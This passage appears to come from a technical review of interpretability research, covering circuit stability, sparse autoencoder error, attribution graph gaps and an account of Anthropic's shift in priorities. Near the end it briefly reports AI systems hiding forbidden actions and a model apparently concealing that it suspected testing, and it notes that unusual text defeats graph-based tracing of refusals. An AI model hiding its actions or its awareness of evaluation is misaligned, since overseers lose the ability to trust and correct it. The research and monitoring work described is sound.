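Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first of two steps and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 4 and 1. The old score is ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. The new score is lower, at 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3, because the gradient of 4 applies to only a tenth of the change.

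Wu and colleagues tested both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, using three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from the new method overlapped with one another at least as much as circuits from the old method did, and were about equally faithful.

Changes caused by rephrasing were harder to remove. The researchers found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small on each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over all templates could therefore produce a circuit that describes neither group. The researchers also examined the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The increase therefore doesn't show that the model had merged its methods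 for one task.

According to Wu and colleagues, the mismatches on individual prompts that Miller and colleagues reported are mostly harmless. The worst scores tend to occur when the model's own effect is small, because the circuit's error is divided by the size of that effect. An error of 0.1 counts as 20% if the model's effect is 0.5, but as 2,000% if the effect is 0.005.

### Different structures that transfer

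Two templates' circuits may overlap little and still work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether structural differences matter. Their task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They used ACDC, which removes connections whose loss barely changes the output, to extract a circuit for each of three prompt samples per condition. Across five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

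In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, close to the 0.39 for circuits from different samples of the same band. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79. Most of the variation between circuits therefore comes from the choice of prompts, not from specialisation by word frequency.

The researchers then added the connections that appeared under only one condition to the core shared by all five. These connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97% as much as on their own. Hardly any of them recurred in all three samples. Connections found under at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to tell. In a repeat with 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, condition-specific connections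 also transferred broadly.

But whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were right 92% of the time on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands were right only 72% of the time on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

As a positive control, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two cues relied on different components. The circuits for the two cues had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one cue didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they give different answers, but not two redundant mechanisms that both copy correctly, because each would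 transfer perfectly, like the circuits with A only and B only in the example above. So the transfer results alone don't justify the paper's title. The connections that most circuits share are better evidence for one mechanism.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The same experiments show how much a circuit's score can depend on what the evaluation leaves intact. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces the signal on the other 49, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is part of the circuit.

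In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions was about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at source level. This 85-point gap was the largest Bayat Makou and colleagues found, while the smallest model's gap was 22 points. Source-level evaluation could raise the average accuracy of the largest model's full circuits by at most 12 points, because they were already right about 88% of the time at edge level. But an analyst who used only source-level scores would have mistaken the shared core for a nearly complete circuit.

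### Different settings that lead to different claims

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of an analyst's choices at once for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small: the objective used to find the circuit, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. The study aimed to test whether circuits are stable enough for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

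Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's admission rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine claims about where in the model it lies and how many components it involves. The most common claim was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the next was a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). The chance that two combinations agree is the sum of the nine squared shares:

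$$0.411^2 + 0.285^2 + \dots \approx 0.268$$

The claims therefore differed in 73.2% of pairs. If all analysts had to use the same score, the most influential of the seven choices, the claims would still differ in 59.4% of pairs.

Much of the disagreement is about size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and dropped component counts from the claims, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs on average. The claims differed in 34 to 58% of pairs for circuits of up to 2,000 connections, depending on the size, while larger circuits all received the same claim.

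Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeed on the same examples. They agreed on 60.3% of verdicts, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from unrelated verdicts. The reported kappa implies a $p_e$ of about 59.7%:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

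A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

### Why the two studies disagree

The admission rules explain part of the conflict. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words it came from. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 connections, and the least accurate size group was right about 51% of the time. Just over half of Mahale's circuits qualified through comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, so they may not be able to do the task alone. The rule admitted 99.7% of the candidates judged this way but only 22% of those judged by sufficiency, which measures what a circuit can do by itself. Circuits that mostly guess can be expected to have unrelated successes,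 but guessing can't be the whole explanation because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%.

The way each study reports agreement also matters. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, but this figure doesn't correct for chance. Circuits that are right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on

$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\%$$

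of examples. At 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. These are roughly the accuracies of the circuits in the 1.4-billion and 410-million-parameter models. The raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the Pythia circuits succeed on the same examples, and on this point the two studies may be closer than they appear.

Mahale's kappa may also be flawed, because the random seed in that study selects which prompts to use. If two circuits were scored on different prompts, their verdicts would be unrelated regardless of how the circuits behaved. Calculating kappa only for pairs with the same seed and prompt wording would rule this out.

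The studies also differ in task and method. Copying a repeated sequence is simpler than working out who receives a drink, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings for their main results. When they switched to attribution patching with integrated gradients, the new circuits overlapped with the ACDC ones by only 0.28 to 0.60. At the same size, the new circuits were right on only 2 to 15% of examples in the four larger models. Mahale's median overlap of 0.04 is much lower, partly because some of the paired circuits differ greatly in size. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.001 with one of 10,000, and 18% of Mahale's pairs combine these two sizes.

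The results are therefore compatible. Changing the inputs while keeping the settings fixed can produce circuits that look different but transfer well, and changing the settings can produce circuits that differ in size, quality and location. Neither study shows whether accurate circuits of equal size, found with different settings and scored on the same prompts, do the same thing. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

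### What each remedy guarantees

The simplest remedy is to extract the circuit many times and keep the connections that appear in most runs. This raised the accuracy of the Pythia circuits by about 5 percentage points. Repeating the extraction removes sampling noise but not errors that every run shares, such as an unsuitable ablation.

Testing each circuit on every other condition shows whether it is useful beyond the prompts used to find it. A negative result is stronger when the experiment is larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their experiment would reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

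Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether the search found anything. Each of the 75 Pythia circuits outperformed 100 random ones. Mahale found that the sizes have to match. In the pooled data, claims from random circuits differed less often than claims from discovered ones (68% versus 73%), because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always produces the same claim. At equal sizes, the claims differed in 42% of pairs of random circuits and 27% of pairs of discovered ones.

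Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the dataset. They run any circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the data and record how often it selects each component. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, and certified as outside it if its rejection rate is. The method makes no decision about the rest. If each example is left out of a subset with probability $p$, the guarantee covers up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples:

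$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. A random subset leaves out all five changed examples with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the change then has no effect on the result. The change can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 0.41, so a component selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in a majority of them (more than 54%).

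In GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or higher accuracy. But five examples is a small change to a dataset of a thousand, whereas a bootstrap sample typically leaves out more than a third. The guarantee also doesn't cover a different ablation or search method, and an irrelevant component would be certified if the method always selected it.

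*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers another kind of guarantee, for the score of a circuit that an analyst already has. It uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the analyst checks the result. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance. If the analyst keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, the interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

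They also let an analyst concentrate on suspected failures, provided that the average is reweighted. Suppose that suspicious prompts make up 10% of the intended distribution but half of the tests, and that a circuit scores 0.60 on them and 0.95 on the others. The plain average is 0.775, while the correct one is

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.915$$

Asiaee studied indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small and found that the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods. The bounds apply only to the stated inputs and interventions, and a second circuit that is incompatible with the first could have equally good bounds.

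## Measuring what the explanation leaves out

Two analysts who find the same circuit may have missed the same things. Researchers can measure some of these omissions, such as the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Other omissions result from the method's design and don't lower any of its scores.

### The part of an activation that an SAE misses

At every token, an SAE leaves an error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that the curve that best fits this error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. This suggests that the error isn't only due to dictionaries being too small to hold all the features.

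Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in this error. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and searched for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. A good fit would suggest that the SAE is missing whole directions. If the dictionary has nothing along some direction $u$, the error contains $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is a linear function of $x$. Other mistakes are harder to predict with a linear function. For example, if the SAE drops a feature at strength 0.5 because it is below the threshold but keeps it at strength 3, the error is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it doesn't grow in proportion to the feature.

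Depending on the SAE, the linear prediction accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe accounting for 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared length. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs, which could partly explain why the error is predictable. It can't be the whole explanation, because the predicted errors would then point in the same direction as the activations, and their cosine with the activations was only about 0.5.

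Predicting the error with $B$ does not explain it, because nobody has described what the entries of $B$ mean. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, $B$ has about 5.3 million entries.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how much of the activation both the SAE and the linear prediction miss. Invented figures for two SAEs with the same L0 show the pattern they found in the middle layers of the Gemma models:

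| | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the SAE misses | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of this that is linearly predictable | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Variance that both miss | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The larger SAE has a smaller error, but only because the predictable part shrinks. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, although it shrank somewhat in other layers. The researchers conclude that the features a larger SAE would add are mostly in the predictable part, and that larger dictionaries may never capture the unpredictable part.

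To check whether the two parts differ in kind, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the parts differ in kind. The researchers also tried keeping the dictionary and using a slower search to choose the active features. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so poor choices by the encoder are probably not the main cause of that part.

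### Whether the error affects the output

The SAE's error matters little to an explanation of the model's behaviour if it has little effect on later layers. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Even the unpredictable part therefore matters, because the model predicts text worse without it.

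An experiment by Gurnee suggested that SAE errors are unusually damaging, because they raised the model's loss more than random vectors of the same length did. Later studies found that the difference disappears if the comparison vector points along the difference between two real activations. Changes in most random directions have little effect on a model's output, so comparing SAE errors with them makes the errors look unusually harmful. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes in directions along which the model's activations normally vary.

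The error also matters in circuits of SAE features. In Marks and colleagues' circuits for subject-verb agreement, ablating the errors in the residual stream did much more damage than ablating those in the MLP and attention outputs.

Features in earlier layers may explain little of the error in a later one. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, but these accounted for at most about 10% of the error. Most of it would still have no known source in a circuit diagram.

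### Why the percentages are not shares of behaviour

The largest CLTs had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this does not mean that they explain 88.5% and 78.3% of what these models do.

One reason is that reconstruction error is usually a ratio of squared lengths. An error of 11.5% therefore means the missing vector is typically about a third as long as the variation it is compared with (√0.115 ≈ 0.34), and an error of 21.7% means it is nearly half as long.

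The size of an error also doesn't determine its effect. Suppose that an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (3, 0). The squared error is 10% of the output's squared length. This error has no effect if the model's answer depends only on the first number, but if the answer depends only on the second, the transcoder has missed all the relevant information. Errors can also build up from layer to layer, which helps explain why the 18-layer model's replacement matched it on only about half of the test prompts.

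An average also hides the prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for a macro that steals passwords, written in scrambled letters and random capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, and the graph contains refusal features at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so an analyst can't trace what caused the refusal. The text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, which makes large errors likely. This is a serious limitation for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

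Reconstruction error also counts every active feature as explained, even if no one understands it. Ameisen and colleagues consider another major source of error to be the gap between their labels and what the features represent. Their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

### What pruning removes

Even a graph with few error nodes is too large to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and count the removed nodes as errors when they recalculate the completeness score. The results below are for one acronym prompt, and the 55-node version uses their default setting.

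| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing a node lowers the score more as the graph gets smaller. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.0004 per node, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.0043 per node, about ten times as much. The default setting is therefore a compromise between a graph that people can read and one that covers more of the computation.

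A completeness score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the 55 nodes would produce 70% of the answer's probability, or that the model would give the same answer 70% of the time. It also isn't comparable with the 87% for the indirect object circuit, which researchers measured by running the model with the other heads ablated.

The simplified diagrams in the case studies leave out still more, because they show only the groups of features that the analysts find most noteworthy. On an addition prompt, for example, they may omit features that represent "this is a math problem", even though the model needs them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because a low score might only reflect such omissions.

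### Why attention went where it did

An attribution graph could have no error nodes and still omit the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" connect directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the output.

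This shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting". An induction head probably attended to the word that followed the previous "Aunt". The graph can't include this step because it takes the attention patterns as given. Older circuits made of attention heads do include it, so the newer method is worse than the older one on this prompt.

The omission is worse when the model reaches its answer mainly by choosing where to attend. In another example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature active on the text following "(b)". It contains nothing about how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

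The researchers then found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers suspect that the features draw attention to the right option, after which an attention head copies its letter. But they can't exclude other explanations, such as the model marking "B" and "1945" as belonging together and then attending directly to the letter.

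The usual intervention experiments don't reveal this kind of omission either, because they also hold attention patterns fixed. If a feature affects the answer only by redirecting attention, suppressing it then has no effect, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. The analyst has to let attention change during the intervention to see the feature's effect.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

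Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku about a known person such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so the model can answer. The "can't answer" features are active for an invented name such as Michael Batkin.

Suppose that a "can't answer" feature is active when its input is above 0, and that the question supplies 5. These numbers are invented:

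| Name in the question | Input from the question | Input from known-name features | Total | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Michael Jordan | 5 | −6 | −1 | No |

On the Jordan prompt, the feature's total input is below 0, so the graph has no node for it and omits the edge of −6 that allowed the model to answer. This omission would matter to someone who wants to know why a model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, since something may have wrongly suppressed such features.

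An analyst who already suspects such a feature can add it to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these by comparing prompts about known and unknown names and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This works only if the analyst can think of the right comparison, and it loses one of the method's main advantages, that it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance.

The researchers also suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate. In the example, removing the −6 would raise the total from −1 to 5. But if two known-name features each supplied −6, the total would be −7, and removing either one would only raise it to −1, so a search limited to single ablations would miss the feature. Redundancy causes the same problem when researchers ablate attention heads one at a time.

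### Rules that hold across prompts

A graph for one prompt can't show whether the same connections hold for other prompts. Virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt, revealed general rules for addition. The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* has another successful example, in which features for many specific kinds of harm feed a general feature for harmful requests.

Most virtual weights are harder to interpret because of interference, meaning large weights between features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They tried to filter out the interference by multiplying each weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

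$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average strength of the source feature $s$, giving more weight to tokens on which the target feature $t$ is strongly active. Three invented sources for the same target show what the filter does:

| Source feature | Weight | Average strength with the target | TWERA |
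|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the target | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Always switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The filter correctly removes the unrelated feature. For the real game feature, it keeps two sensible connections, one to another game-name feature and one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and replaces many of the unrelated ones. But it can move a tiny weight to the top of the list because two features often occur together. It also gives a score of zero to a feature that always switches the target off, because the two are never active at once. Features for known names switch off "can't answer" features in this way, so the filter would tend to hide the same connections that graphs for single prompts leave out.

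Virtual weights also omit everything that passes between tokens through attention heads. Because of feature splitting, two prompts that involve the same concept may activate different features for it. An analyst comparing the prompts' graphs could then mistake one general rule for two special cases.

### How often the graphs were informative

Anthropic's companion paper applies attribution graphs to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of new research, the method worked reliably on only about 25% of the prompts studied. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a graph would be informative on random text. Still, a rate this low means the published case studies are a poor guide to what an analyst should expect from a new prompt.

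The 25% is a share of prompts, and even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. The table lists what each approach is known to miss. The measured figures have different units, so a smaller number doesn't mean a better explanation.

| Approach | Measured remainder | Not included in that figure |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Reconstruction error, of which 15–72% is linearly predictable | How the features arise and what later layers do with them |
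| Natural language autoencoder | 20–40% of the activation's variance | False claims in the description |
| Indirect object circuit | 13% of the difference between the names' logits | What the MLPs compute |
| CLT | Error of 11.5% (18-layer model) or 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Whether the CLT skips steps |
| Pruned attribution graph | Completeness lower than 1 by 0.13 (236 nodes) or 0.30 (55 nodes) | Causes of attention, inactive features, other prompts |
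| Diagram of grouped features | None | Features omitted as uninteresting |
| Virtual weights | None | Connections through attention heads |

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Of these gaps, the missing explanation of attention has seen the clearest progress. Before normalisation, an attention head's score for how much one token should attend to another depends on both tokens' activations. If $x_q$ is the activation at the token that is attending (the query) and $x_k$ the one at the token it might attend to (the key), the score is, apart from a scaling factor,

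$$s = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Replacing each activation with a sum of features and an error, $x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + e_q$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j d_j + e_k$, gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(d_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms that contain } e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, and it can raise or lower the score. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used such pairs to study attention. On multiple-choice questions, they found heads in which a query-side feature meaning roughly "an answer is needed here" pairs with a key-side "correct answer" feature. This supplies the step missing from the World War II graph. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 10,000 for a single head when each of two tokens has 100 active features.

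A study in Anthropic's November 2025 research update used these pairs to explain a strange failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

The researchers considered three explanations. The harmful statement might change which answer the model represents as correct, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. A late layer might reverse the attention heads' choice, but the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option. The third explanation was that something interferes with attention, and the researchers traced this interference to a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side, which is normally active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This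 feature pairs with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowers the attention score.

Invented contributions to the two options' scores show how this could work:

| Pair of features | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer needed" and "correct answer" | +3 | +1 |
| "Refuse and redirect" and "harm detection" | −4 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |

The wrong option gets the higher score even though the model still represents the other option as correct. Without the second row, the correct option would win by 3 to 1. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature in the real model raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%.

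General damage to the model would be unlikely to raise its accuracy, so the improvement is good evidence that the feature matters. It doesn't alone show that the feature acts through attention. Suppressing the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is better evidence that it does.

The strength of the pairing is less convincing. Its contribution was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. If contributions were normally distributed, about 1 pair in 3,000 would be at least that negative, or about three of the 10,000 pairs in the example above. An analyst who searched all 10,000 could therefore find such a value by chance.

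The account is also incomplete. In the invented example, suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option would raise its total from −1 to 3, so the model should choose it. In the real model, this intervention didn't consistently restore the right answer. Strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option worked better, raising accuracy to 81%, but it required changes at more layers. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm together, so suppressing one isn't enough. Error terms also interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the researchers haven't fully described. Pairs of features can explain where attention goes, but the dictionary's reconstruction errors limit that explanation.

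### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had changed its aims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's earlier focus as a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult. The team now prioritises research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studies of how models think and generalise that don't require understanding every mechanism.

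Besides the difficulty of complete explanation, Lindsey points to a growing need for the work. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal fewer problems. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely, and judging progress by experimental results.

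One approach that Anthropic pursues instead of complete circuits is to translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which do this, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders helped find cases in which the model appeared to suspect it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the autoencoders' descriptions did better than those without.

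Such an audit can succeed without explaining every part of an activation. An investigator can use a description as a lead and check it by other means, so a false claim does less harm than it would in a circuit. Continuous monitors have a different weakness, because nobody follows up the problems they fail to flag. According to Lindsey, text translations of this kind already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the translations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
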